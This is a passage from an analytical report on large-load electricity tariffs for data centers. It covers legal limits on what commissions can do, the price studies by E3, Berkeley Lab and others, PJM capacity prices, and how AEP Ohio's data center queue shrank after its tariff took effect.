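These cases suggest several limits on what a commission could do with large-load tariffs, though state laws differ and Ohio's Supreme Court could still change the outcome there.

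A commission could not use a tariff to keep data centers out, because the duty to serve applies to any customer that signs the contract, posts the collateral and pays its bills. PUCO tolerated AEP Ohio's moratorium because the grid was short of capacity and the pause was temporary, and it made the utility resume connecting data centers when the tariff took effect. A commission can refuse an unneeded power plant, as North Carolina's did, but its reason must relate to cost or need.

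A commission would also struggle to impose harsher terms on frontier training sites based on what companies do with the computers. PUCO justified the data center tariff by citing the risk to other customers. A commission could perhaps argue that a training site is more likely to close early than an ordinary cloud data center, and under Ohio's "reasonable basis" test it might not need to measure the difference. But it would still need evidence about electricity costs or financial risk, and a belief that the AI systems are dangerous wouldn't count.

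Charges must also be related to cost. Virginia's commission said it wanted a "fair and reasonable — but not excessive" allocation to large customers. In Ohio, one opponent asked PUCO to dismiss the case, arguing that AEP Ohio's filing was really a request for a rate increase, which would have required full financial evidence. PUCO refused because the tariff required stronger commitments but didn't raise rates. A commission that added a surcharge to discourage data centers would lose that defense. Legislatures have more freedom, and Virginia's lawmakers agreed on a temporary energy tax in 2026 after a fight over data center tax breaks.

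Finally, the division between state and federal authority leaves a gap in the protection. In the AEP Ohio case, Buckeye Power and American Municipal Power, which supply Ohio's local public utilities and cooperatives, wanted money from data centers' minimum bills and exit fees to reduce transmission rates. Their customers help pay for the same transmission lines through rates that FERC approves. PUCO answered that wholesale costs were outside its authority.

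If a data center in central Ohio closes early, PUCO can therefore return the exit fee to AEP Ohio's customers, but it can't guarantee a share to a neighboring town with its own utility. Cost recovery agreements like those See described could help, because FERC regulates the transmission rates the town pays.

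## Price studies: who pays for data center growth

A large-load tariff can make a data center pay for the equipment its utility builds, but other customers' bills may still rise because the tariff charges too little or because the data center pushes up the market price of power for everyone. Consultants working for the data center industry have concluded that other customers haven't subsidized data centers so far. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes billions of dollars in higher charges to data centers. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the consultants mostly compare a data center's bill with the cost of serving it, while the monitor estimates how much less everyone would have paid without data centers.

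### Whether a data center covers its own cost

Much of the industry's evidence comes from the consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics (E3). *Tailored for Scale* (Riu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares Amazon data centers' electric bills with the marginal cost of serving them, meaning the extra cost the utility takes on to do so. In all four utility territories studied, in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi, the payments at least covered that cost. The surplus came to $33,500 per megawatt in 2025, or about $3.4 million for a 100 MW site. A surplus reduces what the utility has to collect from its other customers.

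Amazon funded the study, supplied the data and reviewed the analysis. A bigger problem is that the projections to 2030, which show a surplus of up to $60,650 per megawatt, assess each site in isolation. A region's spare capacity may be enough for its first data center but probably not for its fiftieth.

E3 had also studied Virginia as a whole in 2024 for the state legislature's audit commission. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), an E3 review funded by the Data Center Coalition, reports that the Virginia study found no significant past or present cost shift from data centers to households. But E3 warned in the Virginia study that when demand grows quickly, data centers can underpay until the next rate case updates each customer class's share of costs. E3 also thought growth was unlikely to lower rates soon unless utilities invested heavily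 in advance.

*Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) is the E3 study most relevant to large-load tariffs. It models a hypothetical 100 MW data center on GS-5, Dominion's tariff with a 14-year contract and minimum bills. CloudHQ, a data center developer, funded the study and reviewed it before publication. The model assumes that Dominion has no spare capacity and must build or buy everything the site needs. In the base case, 60% of the supply comes from PJM's market and the rest is split equally among new solar, wind, gas and batteries. The table gives lifetime totals, discounted to 2025 dollars.

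| $ million | Cheaper supply | Base case | Costlier supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of serving the site | 670 | 799 | 927 |
| Revenue from the site | 836 | 836 | 836 |
| Net benefit to other customers | 166 | 37 | −92 |

In E3's *An Empirical Analysis of Data Center Grid Utilization, Cost-of-Service and Revenue Contributions* (2026), the data center covers its costs in two cases out of three. The base-case margin is under 5% of the cost, so a modest overrun on a gas plant would erase it. The revenue figure also looks doubtful. Bertolacini and colleagues list demand charges of $236 million, energy charges of $44 million and riders (surcharges for costs such as fuel) of $456 million, which add up to $736 million. If that is the right total, the base case becomes a net cost of $63 million. The rider figure is a guess, because GS-5's riders weren't final and E3 substituted those from an older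 rate. The paper links to the full Excel model, so outsiders can check the figures.

### Retail prices since 2019

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal lab, studied what electricity customers in each state paid. Average US electricity prices rose 29% from 2019 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation. But Beer and colleagues report that inflation-adjusted prices generally fell in the states where demand grew fastest and rose in states where demand shrank, probably because higher sales spread the grid's fixed costs over more electricity. The California utility PG&E estimates that each gigawatt of new load can cut bills by 1%. The Berkeley Lab researchers linked price increases to other factors, including wildfire and storm spending, natural gas prices and payments to owners of rooftop solar panels.

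These are correlations between state averages, and an average can fall without anyone paying less. Suppose a state sells half its power to households at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and half to businesses at 9 cents, for an average of 12 cents. New data centers then add 20% to sales and pay 8 cents. The average drops to 11.3 cents, but existing customers pay the same prices as before. This effect can't explain everything, since residential prices also fell in North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska, where commercial and industrial demand grew substantially.

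Berkeley Lab found one exception to the pattern, in PJM, where data centers were one of several causes of a jump in the price of generating capacity.

In a 2026 Georgia Tech working paper, *The Local Economic Effects of Data Center Entry*, Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng tried to isolate the effect of data centers on electricity prices. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing price changes in counties that got a data center with changes over the same years in counties that didn't. Their data run from 2010 to 2024 and cover three years before and after each opening. According to a summary by Beer and colleagues, prices in counties that share a utility with few neighbors rose about 5.0% overall, 3.6% for households and 6.6% for industry. Elsewhere the estimates were weaker or not statistically significant.

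Yue and Zeng attribute the weaker results to measurement. A utility spreads its costs over its whole territory, so a neighboring county without a data center also pays more, and the comparison understates the effect. The study could also overstate the effect, because companies may choose counties where growth would have raised prices anyway. The median data center in the study opened with only 10 MW, too small for the Ohio, Indiana or Virginia tariffs to cover. The paper is decent evidence that households in some small utility territories paid more under the old rates, but it can't show how a gigawatt campus affects prices under the new ones.

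### A simulation of Texas

The newest study, *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026), simulates the ERCOT grid, which covers most of Texas. The researchers, from Oregon State University and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a federal lab, placed 371 announced data center projects, totaling 38.9 GW by 2030, at their reported locations. They used one model to find the cheapest mix of new power plants, batteries and lines and to calculate wholesale prices from May to October. They used a second model, of a synthetic but realistic Texas grid, to estimate the cost of reinforcing individual lines.

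With 2023 weather, the average wholesale price rose from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour, which added 1.12 cents per kilowatt-hour to a household's cost. Reinforcing the grid cost $32.4 billion, or $2.72 billion a year, and added another 0.52 cents. The total increase was 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase.

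Zhou and colleagues also give a figure of 1.87 cents, and the difference comes entirely from how Texas divides the cost of the lines. The state charges customers according to their demand during the four summer system peaks. If the data centers count in that total, they pay about $0.82 billion of the $2.72 billion a year, or 30%. If they don't count, everyone else has to cover their 30%:

$$\frac{0.52}{1 - 0.30} \approx 0.75, \qquad 1.12 + 0.75 = 1.87$$

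The lines and wholesale power cost the same either way. The higher figure is a realistic risk because a data center can avoid most of the charge by switching to its own generators during those four peaks. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires a review of the method.

A tariff that made data centers pay for every new line would remove only 0.52 cents of the effect on households, leaving 1.12 cents. This is the strongest evidence so far that rules about infrastructure costs would leave most of that effect in place, at least in Texas.

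The estimate ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents with other years' weather, and allowing new gas plants beside the data centers cuts the 2023 figure to 0.92 cents. The scenario includes every announced project, though developers won't build them all. But the wholesale effect doesn't shrink in proportion to the load, and is still 0.67 cents with only a quarter of it. The main estimate also leaves out the part of any price above $5,000 per megawatt-hour, the Texas market's cap on offers. That part averages $15.95 per megawatt-hour across the five years of weather, more than the whole 2023 wholesale increase. The model has perfect foresight, and in it Texas adds the right lines alongside the right power plants. If Texas could add only power plants and batteries, the yearly investment would be $16.7 billion instead of $4.5 billion.

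### PJM's capacity prices

Data centers have affected prices most visibly in PJM's capacity auctions, which Texas doesn't have. PJM aims to buy enough capacity to meet its reliability requirement, which is its forecast of peak demand plus a reserve. It pays every power plant whose offer it accepts the same price per megawatt per day and charges the cost to the companies that supply electricity to customers, which generally pass it on.

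The results below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Each delivery year runs from June to May. The uncapped price is PJM's simulation of the auction price without the cap it agreed on with state governors.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Simulated uncapped price | Total | Reserve margin (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No cap | $2.2 billion | 20.4% (17.7%) |
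| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No cap | $14.7 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% (18.6%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% (20.0%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% (20.0%) |

To cover a household that needs 2 kilowatts of capacity, a supplier would pay about $21 a year at the 2024/25 price and $243 at the 2027/28 price, a difference of almost $19 a month.

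The 2027/28 auction, held in December 2025, was the first in which the whole region fell short. PJM bought 134,479 MW at the capped price (PJM 2025). *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints* (Liu and Mays 2026) puts the shortfall at 6,623 MW, while PJM's later report gives 6,516 MW. Large loads, 97% of them data centers, had added more than 5,000 MW to the forecast since the previous auction, which accounts for most of the gap. PJM turned down only about 1,400 MW of offers, so accepting all of them would not have closed the gap.

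Minimum bills, exit fees and collateral do almost nothing to stop data centers from raising capacity prices for other utilities' customers, because a data center in Virginia can pay its own utility in full and still raise the capacity price for a household in New Jersey.

Beer and colleagues at E3 estimated what caused the increase of about $241 in PJM's capacity price between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions. A 3.2 GW rise in peak demand added $121. Power plant retirements and other supply changes added $89, and new PJM rules, including lower reliability ratings for fossil fuel plants, added $82. Other changes lowered the price by about $50. The effect of each cause depends on which others are already in place, so E3 averaged each effect over every possible order of adding the causes.

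At the new price, customers adding 3.2 GW of demand would pay about $315 million a year for capacity. But a price increase of $121 per MW-day across all the capacity PJM bought comes to about $6 billion a year. Electricity suppliers that own plants or hold long-term contracts avoid some of that cost, and the rest goes to power plant owners.

The market monitor reaches a similar share by instead estimating what the auctions would have cost with less data center load. It found that data centers were responsible for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). The cap holds this figure down, since without it the 2028/29 auction alone would have cost $13.3 billion more. The data center share is smaller, at 9%, when the total also includes energy and transmission. Howland (2026), in *Data center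 load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reported that PJM's total wholesale costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion so far in 2026.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, blame high prices on PJM's modeling more than on data centers. They rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and they argue that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy data on AI data centers, so it has customers on one side of this argument. But their claim and the monitor's could both be right. When supply is this tight, removing either cause would lower the price a lot, so the shares that people assign to different causes can add up to more than 100%.

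### Is a higher price a cost shift?

Liu and Mays argue that a price increase does not prove that data centers have imposed a cost on others. New demand raises the price of most things, and a higher capacity price rewards whoever builds the next power plant. In their view, a cost-causation argument requires a cost that market prices leave out, such as a network upgrade. Without such a cost, they see shielding existing customers as a decision about who should be better off.

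This is sound economics, but it depends on the higher price bringing in new plants. The 2028/29 auction attracted only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades to existing ones, although prices had been roughly ten times their 2024/25 level for three auctions. PJM held the auction about 23 months before delivery instead of the usual three years, and Beer and colleagues cite an estimate that new generation in PJM has historically taken eight years to come online. Until supply catches up, the higher price mostly transfers money from customers to the owners of existing plants.

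The price cap protects households, but it also lets a new data center pay $325 for capacity that is worth more. Liu and Mays modeled a rule that makes data centers supply their own capacity. When prices could move freely, the rule changed little because data centers paid the full cost either way. When prices were capped and there was a severe shortage of turbines and transformers, the rule improved overall welfare because it made data centers pay the real cost of the capacity they needed.

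Speculative load makes the transfer harder to defend. Howland reported that consumer advocates and the monitor wanted PJM to take data centers out of its forecast before the December auction, and warned that leaving them in could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

### Prices so far and future stranding

The retail price studies offer little evidence about stranding because the Berkeley Lab data cover years when demand from data centers was rising. A study of electricity prices in 1972 would probably have found that growth lowered them, but a year later growth slowed sharply and left utilities with half-built reactors. Beer and colleagues accept that the risk is real and argue that large-load tariffs can manage it, but add that many of the protections haven't yet faced a full test, such as a rate case.

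Consumer advocates also point to transmission costs that are already reaching bills. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found 130 local transmission projects connecting data centers in seven PJM states in 2024, costing about $4.4 billion. Utilities described only six as free to other customers. Beer and colleagues note that some data centers may have paid part of the cost through contracts that the filings don't show, so the total is an upper limit on the cost shift. Virginia now lets Dominion collect part of such costs upfront, but a gap remains for the costs of the wider network. Advocates from five states complained that FERC's June 2026 order to PJM didn't settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

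Bertolacini and colleagues did model stranding directly. In their worst case, Dominion invests $415 million for the 100 MW data center and it never opens. Under the previous rate, other customers could have to pay the whole amount. Under GS-5, a $215 million exit fee and $142 million in collateral would reduce that to $57 million, which they describe as an 86% improvement.

The 86% figure appears to count the same money twice. Collateral normally secures a debt, so a customer that pays its exit fee gets the collateral back. If the customer pays the fee, $200 million remains uncovered, and the improvement is about 52%. If it goes bankrupt and Dominion recovers only the collateral, $273 million remains uncovered. Dominion could probably reuse or sell much of the capacity, which would reduce either shortfall.

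The effect of one data center on bills is tiny. E3 spreads its $57 million over Dominion's sales, which would add about 4 cents a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. With $200 million uncovered, the increase would be about 15 cents. But if a slump in AI spending stopped 4,000 MW of projects at once, it would be about $6 a month by the same calculation.

Households are unlikely to face the highest market prices and the largest stranded costs at the same time, because data centers push up prices while they are growing and strand costs when growth stops. A slump big enough to strand power lines would probably lower capacity prices, which would help households served by AEP Ohio, whose customers get their power through the market. In Virginia, Dominion owns power plants, and Beer and colleagues cite a finding that its customers saw only a minor effect from the recent price jump.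 Those customers would gain less from a fall in prices, and they would still have to pay for any plant that Dominion had built for data centers and couldn't use elsewhere.

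## What happened to load queues after the rules took effect

A slump could strand a lot of cost or very little, depending on how many of the queued data centers would ever have opened. The best evidence comes from Ohio, where AEP Ohio had a long queue before its data center tariff took effect on July 23, 2025. The utility recounted the megawatts in its queue after developers had to pay for a study, and again after they had to sign a contract.

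| Megawatts | Central Ohio | Rest of the territory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested before the tariff | about 30,000 | not counted | about 30,000 |
| Developer paid for a study (September 2025) | 9,808 | 3,215 | 13,023 |
| Developer signed a contract (by February 2026) | 4,842 | 800 | 5,642 |

Developers requested 30,000 MW in central Ohio but paid for studies of only 13,023 MW, 57% less, and then signed contracts for 57% less than that. The first comparison is not exact, because the 13,023 MW include four sites outside central Ohio. In central Ohio alone, developers paid for studies of a third of the requested megawatts and signed contracts for a sixth. The study figures come from a letter to customers (AEP Ohio, 2025). The contract figures come from the utility's February 12, 2026 letter to PUCO, which New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline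 shrinks further* summarizes.

The starting figure is also rough. According to RTO Insider's *AEP Ohio Asks PUCO for Data Center-specific Tariffs*, AEP Ohio was already citing 30 GW when it applied for the tariff in May 2024. Its parent, American Electric Power (AEP), told PJM in September 2025 that the queue held 38 GW. Waiting cost nothing during the moratorium, so a developer that had lost interest had no reason to tell the utility.

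Developers had signed for another 12,219 MW before the tariff took effect, which brings the data center load under contract to 17,861 MW. For comparison, AEP Ohio's total peak demand has been between 8,000 and 10,500 MW in recent years, Evans reports in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*.

### Why developers left

The study fee was at most $100,000 per site, or $3.6 million for all 36 sites, and a developer also needed control of its site. Developers dropped about 17,000 MW of requests at this stage. The fee was small compared with a campus worth billions of dollars, so most of those requests probably lacked a site or a backer, or had a better option in another state. But PUCO had already approved the contract terms, and a developer that didn't intend to sign had no reason to pay for the study, so some may have withdrawn because of the collateral and minimum bills.

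The next 7,381 MW are harder to explain, because these developers had sites and had paid for studies but still didn't sign. AEP Ohio planned to send out the contracts in late November 2025 and give developers 60 days to sign and another 30 to post collateral. The energy analytics firm Enverus estimated that the tariff can add nearly $10 million to the first-year costs of a 100 MW site, according to *Utilities adopt large load tariffs to cope with the costs* (Jaffe, 2025).

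Companies in the queue had also just learned when they would get power. AEP Ohio's study found that the utility couldn't reliably serve any of the 13,023 MW until a new regional line was finished. The utility assumed that PJM would choose a 765-kilovolt line from Indiana, which would be ready in about the last quarter of 2031. Another 4,353 MW in central Ohio would need a second regional upgrade, which the utility assumed for planning would be ready in 2033. A company that needed power in 2028 therefore had reason to leave the queue even if the contract terms were mild.

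The regional figures give some reason to doubt that the wait was the main reason for leaving. Central Ohio lost 51% of its load, while the other areas lost 75%. If the wait had been the main reason, central Ohio should have lost the larger share, because 44% of its load had the 2033 date and all of the load elsewhere had the 2031 date. However, the other areas had only four sites, so one large cancellation could account for the difference, and a six-year wait is already very long for a data center.

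### Duplicates, deterred projects and relocations

AEP Ohio's director of data center integration told Tomich (2026), in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, that the tariff separated real projects from "tire kickers". Navarro and Knoll's case study for the national association of state regulators also treats Ohio as an example of a tariff filtering out speculative load. It relies on press reports and stops at the 13 GW figure.

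Duplicate requests must account for some of the drop. Jaffe reports that the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie was tracking 134 GW of proposed US data centers in late 2025, far less than developers had requested from grid operators, and that the firm attributed the gap partly to developers holding places in several queues.

Duplicate requests and projects driven away by the tariff look the same in Ohio's records. A developer might have applied in both Ohio and Texas and then built in Texas. If it always preferred Texas, the tariff removed a request that would never have led to a data center in Ohio. If it preferred Ohio but couldn't raise the collateral, the tariff cost Ohio a data center. Telling these cases apart would require knowing which projects left, what their developers did next and why.

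The tariff also doesn't directly test whether a project is real. Companies with strong credit and plenty of cash post no collateral, while a developer with land, permits and an interested tenant may be unable to raise it. The published totals aren't broken down by credit rating, so the 7,381 MW could include sound projects with weak backers. They also don't show whether any of that load was meant for frontier training.

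The moratorium also complicates the comparison. By July 2025, AEP Ohio's queue held more than two years of real demand from central Ohio that would have become contracts without the moratorium. Some of the 4,842 MW signed there is this backlog, so a normal year under the tariff could bring in less. The moratorium, not the tariff, probably drove other companies elsewhere during the wait.

No neighboring utility had the same transmission shortage and moratorium but no tariff, so there is no control group for testing the tariff's effect. A general fall in demand for data centers doesn't explain why Ohio's queue shrank, because demand was growing quickly elsewhere. The Texas grid operator received 225 new requests from large customers in 2025, and Navarro and Knoll cite a 270% increase in requested demand since that January. Wood Mackenzie's national count had more than doubled in a year. Something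 in Ohio therefore caused the decline, but the tariff, the moratorium and the long wait for power all remain possible explanations.

The fee step seems to have removed mostly speculative requests. The contract step probably removed both serious and speculative ones, and the delay until 2031 may well have mattered as much as the collateral.

### The contracts signed before the tariff

AEP Ohio applied for the tariff 14 months before it took effect, which gave developers time to sign under the old terms, which had a lower minimum bill. The moratorium prevented developers in central Ohio from doing this, but not those elsewhere in the territory.

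PUCO's order counted 4,400 MW of signed contracts in central Ohio by 2030, so most of the 12,219 MW is either elsewhere or due later. The totals don't include signing dates, so the size of any rush to sign before the tariff is unknown. Such a rush would make the drop look bigger than it was, because some projects that would have signed under the tariff had already signed without it.

The older contracts also limit how much risk the tariff has shifted, because they cover 68% of the contracted megawatts and are exempt from the 85% minimum and the new collateral rules. AEP Ohio warns these customers that their exemption could change in its pending distribution rate case.

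### What the drop changed in the plans

AEP Ohio had an interest in calling the tariff a success. It had proposed the tariff and was defending it in the Ohio Supreme Court, while AEP was seeking similar terms in other states. AEP also gains directly from the terms. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) quotes an earnings call in which the company linked higher revenue partly to contractual minimums.

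The manufacturers, who brought the appeal, have the opposite interest. In a statement quoted by Evans, their president said that the 30,000 MW was a "speculative claim to the media" that AEP never used as a load forecast for planning, and that AEP hadn't changed what it was telling PJM about future demand.

He was mostly right about the 30,000 MW. AEP's forecasts normally include only customers that have signed an agreement, but its *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), a presentation to PJM, made an exception for Ohio. It multiplied the 13,023 MW whose developers had paid the study fee by the 85% minimum bill and added the resulting 11.1 GW to the forecast, although none of those developers had signed a contract. In an earlier note to PJM, AEP had attributed a jump in its 2030 forecast to customers in Ohio and Indiana that wanted to sign but couldn't because the grid was short of capacity.

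The planning number before the contract step was therefore 11.1 GW. AEP Ohio told PUCO that the signed load, 5,642 MW, would now go into PJM's transmission planning. On the same 85% basis, that comes to 4.8 GW, a drop of 6.3 GW. This drop is a much better measure of the contract step's effect than the fall of more than 24 GW that AEP Ohio advertised, and it is still more than the output of six large nuclear reactors.

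The manufacturers also argued that the 13 GW was too high by at least 3.3 GW, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. They have a point, because a billing minimum isn't a forecast of use. If these sites peaked at about half of their requested power, as Texas data centers have on average, they would need only about 6.5 GW of the 13,023 MW, even if developers built every site. The manufacturers' claim that the inflated figure drives up capacity payments was less convincing, because AEP expected these sites to start drawing power in 2031 and PJM's latest capacity auction covers the year that ends in May 2029. The more immediate risk was that PJM would plan transmission lines for these sites.

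The drop may have made some of that construction unnecessary. Adding the 4,842 MW to the current peak and the earlier contracts in PUCO's order gives about 13,200 MW for central Ohio. That is below the 14,500 MW at which AEP Ohio's planners expected to need three new 765-kilovolt lines, but the total leaves out ordinary growth and the customers of neighboring utilities.

Developers that signed could also get power sooner. According to the November letter, the first regional line could serve 5,455 MW of new central Ohio projects, and AEP Ohio said it would move later projects up if earlier ones didn't sign. The signed projects total less than 5,455 MW, so in principle none of them has to wait for the second upgrade. Getting power in 2031 instead of 2033 would be worth a lot to a frontier developer, although 2031 is still late.

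### AEP's contracts in other states

While the Ohio queue was shrinking, AEP's contracted load across all its states was growing. In October 2025 the company had signed agreements for 28 GW of new load by 2030, and by February 2026 it had 56 GW, according to AEP (2026). By October 2026 the total was 84 GW.

Most of the first increase came from Texas, where contracted load rose from 13 GW to 36 GW. T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026) attributes another 3 GW to Ohio and roughly 1 GW each to Oklahoma and Virginia. AEP Ohio reported 5,642 MW of new contracts on the same day, so the two companies must count load differently. This may be because AEP's total covers load expected by 2030, while AEP Ohio's study had given its new customers later dates.

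Some Ohio projects may have moved to Texas. Even if all 7,381 MW that went unsigned in Ohio had gone to AEP's Texas utility, they would account for less than a third of its 23 GW increase. Developers had many other reasons to choose Texas, and the totals don't show whether any of the Texas projects came from Ohio.

AEP's chief executive, Bill Fehrman, said the 56 GW was "not speculative" because customers had signed agreements for all of it. But some agreements commit customers to much less than others. Ohio's letters of agreement cover only construction costs, while the minimum bill comes with an electric service agreement. AEP told PJM in September 2025 that 77% of the projects in its forecast through 2030 had service agreements and 23% had letters. Howland reported that the 36 GW in Texas had letters of agreement. If Texas letters resemble Ohio's, nearly two-thirds of AEP's contracted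 load in February 2026 had no minimum bill yet. However, AEP's finance chief said the largest cloud companies accounted for more than half of the Texas data center load, and those companies can pay.

In the latest increase, AEP's total rose 22% to 84 GW, mainly because of a 10.4 GW data center that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is developing in Ohio (Howland 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). A 22% rise implies an earlier total of about 69 GW, so this project made up roughly two-thirds of the 15 GW increase.

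President Trump announced the 10 GW project at Piketon in southern Ohio in April 2026 (WYSU, 2026). The plans include about 10.2 GW of gas-fired generation and new 765-kilovolt lines that AEP Ohio would build. PJM will study the project under its "state agreement approach", which lets a state volunteer to pay for transmission it wants (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*).

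This project, the biggest AI campus on AEP's books, is almost twice as large as all the load developers signed from the old queue, and Ohio's rules didn't keep it out. But it comes with its own power plants and the president's public support, so it is weak evidence of whether the tariff is workable for an ordinary developer with a 300 MW site.

AEP's spending plans have grown along with the contracts. Its five-year capital plan rose from $72 billion in February 2026 to $78 billion in May and $100 billion in October. If AEP spends this money and the customers don't arrive, the stranded costs could be much larger than the cost of a few substations.

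### Indiana, Georgia, Virginia and Texas

Other states have less to compare, because few utilities have published counts from both before and after their rules took effect.

In September 2025, seven months after Indiana's commission approved Indiana Michigan Power's tariff, AEP forecast that the utility's large customers would add 3,192 MW by 2030. In January 2026 the utility said its demand could nearly double by 2030, partly because of a Google data center in Fort Wayne (Burke, 2026, *State Regulators Approve Indiana Michigan Power Plan to Meet Surging Demand*).

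Some of that load has evidently arrived. The utility has proposed cutting Indiana customers' bills by about $59 million in 2027, which it attributes to load growth and higher revenue from large customers. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would save about $100 a year, according to T&D World's *Indiana Michigan Power Proposes $59 Million Base Rate Reduction for 2027*. So strict terms didn't stop data centers from coming to Indiana, but they may have discouraged some, and customers that signed before the tariff may be providing much of the revenue.

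By April 2026, 15 months after Georgia's commission allowed stricter terms, large customers had committed to more than 15 GW of service from Georgia Power, according to Kahrl and Frick. That is a lot of load for a state with tougher rules, but without the figure from before the rules, we can't tell whether they slowed new commitments.

Virginia isn't useful for comparison yet, because Dominion's GS-5 rate doesn't start until January 2027. The rate was approved 13 months before that date, which gave developers time to sign under the old terms. If Dominion reports a jump in contracts in late 2026 and few in early 2027, developers may have signed early, so the slowdown wouldn't show that the tariff had driven data centers out of Virginia.

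In Texas, Oncor's queue of more than 180 GW consists of requests, while AEP's 36 GW consists of signed letters, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If Oncor's developers dropped out at the same rate as Ohio's, about 34 GW would remain. This is only an illustration, because Ohio's developers faced a wait of at least six years and Oncor's may not. Texas's Senate Bill 6 also addresses duplicate requests more directly than Ohio's tariff does, by requiring large customers to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, though developers wouldn't have to disclose an application in Ohio.

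### The queue for power plants

Power plant developers, who also have to request grid connections, went through a similar change earlier. Holding several places in line was cheap until FERC's Order 2023, issued in July 2023, made it more expensive. The developer of a plant of 200 MW or more must put down a $250,000 study deposit and a second deposit of twice that amount, and normally has to control 90% of the site when it applies. If it withdraws and this harms other projects, it can owe a penalty that rises from twice its study costs at the first stage to 20% of its grid upgrade costs after it signs a connection agreement.

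Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 GW of proposed plants and storage in US queues at the end of 2024, roughly 12% less than a year earlier. This suggests that higher deposits shrink queues, but the evidence has the same weakness as Ohio's. PJM and some other grid operators had largely stopped accepting new requests while they changed their procedures, which would have shortened their queues whatever the deposit.

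Ohio's study step has no withdrawal penalty like the one FERC sets for power plants. FERC's penalty rises as a project advances because a late withdrawal may force the grid operator to redo the studies for the plants behind it in the queue, which can change their costs. A data center developer in Ohio could pay $100,000, let AEP Ohio plan regional upgrades around its 500 MW, and then withdraw in January owing nothing more. A generator of the same size would have put down $750,000 when it applied. Ohio's commitments become much larger than a generator's, but only after the developer signs.

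### Capacity without customers

The best-known case of load that failed to arrive involves four other AEP utilities. Jaffe states as fact that AEP subsidiaries acquired 750 MW of generating capacity for data centers that didn't materialize. The filings confirm the surplus, but they don't confirm that the missing data centers caused it.

The four utilities, Indiana Michigan Power among them, supply their own capacity instead of buying it in PJM's auctions. They may sell some of any surplus in those auctions, up to 1,300 MW. PJM (2025) told FERC that they had already sold 1,237.3 MW for the year starting in June 2026, and it supported their request to sell up to 750 MW more. PJM didn't mention data centers in its filing.

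The data center explanation came from opponents of the request, PJM's market monitor and a trade group of independent power producers. Howland reported that they told FERC the utilities appeared to be offloading capacity acquired for data centers that never came. Both had reasons to object, since the extra supply would compete with the producers' generators and the monitor wanted the limit enforced.

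FERC refused the request in February 2026, saying that AEP had excess capacity because "its own business decisions" had led it to procure more than it needed. Howland thought FERC appeared to echo the opponents' explanation, but the words he quotes don't mention data centers either. Missing data centers probably caused at least part of the surplus, though nobody has shown that they caused all 750 MW.

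The data centers may also have been delayed rather than canceled. A few weeks before the request, AEP was still forecasting that Indiana Michigan Power's large customers would add 1,240 MW in 2026. A six-month delay, the average for large-load projects in Texas, could leave a utility with a year's worth of capacity it doesn't need.

At the price in PJM's main auction for that year, the 750 MW would have earned about $90 million. AEP had argued that the sale would reduce its customers' fuel charges. The market monitor objected that customers already guarantee that these utilities recover their costs, so those customers pay for the surplus when the utilities can't sell it. Indiana Michigan Power's tariff does little to prevent this, because a utility can charge a minimum bill only to a data center that has signed a contract, and it may have to buy capacity before the contract is signed.

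## How large the charges are beside the cost of a frontier site

AEP Ohio's records don't show whether the contract terms drove away the developers that paid for a study and then declined to sign, but comparing the terms with the cost of a site gives a better idea. For a 1,000 MW AI site on Dominion's GS-5 terms, the tariff adds roughly 3.5% to the site's yearly cost. For a company that owns only the building, the same charges are about a fifth of its yearly cost.

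### What 1,000 MW costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits, puts their capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the power that the computers themselves draw. Servers and networking make up $26 billion of this, and buildings, land and utility works make up the other $12 billion. A utility also has to supply power for cooling and other overhead, so total facility power is the quantity closest to contract capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. If the split stays the same, a 1,000 MW site contains about $20.5 billion of chips and networking and $9.5 billion of everything else.

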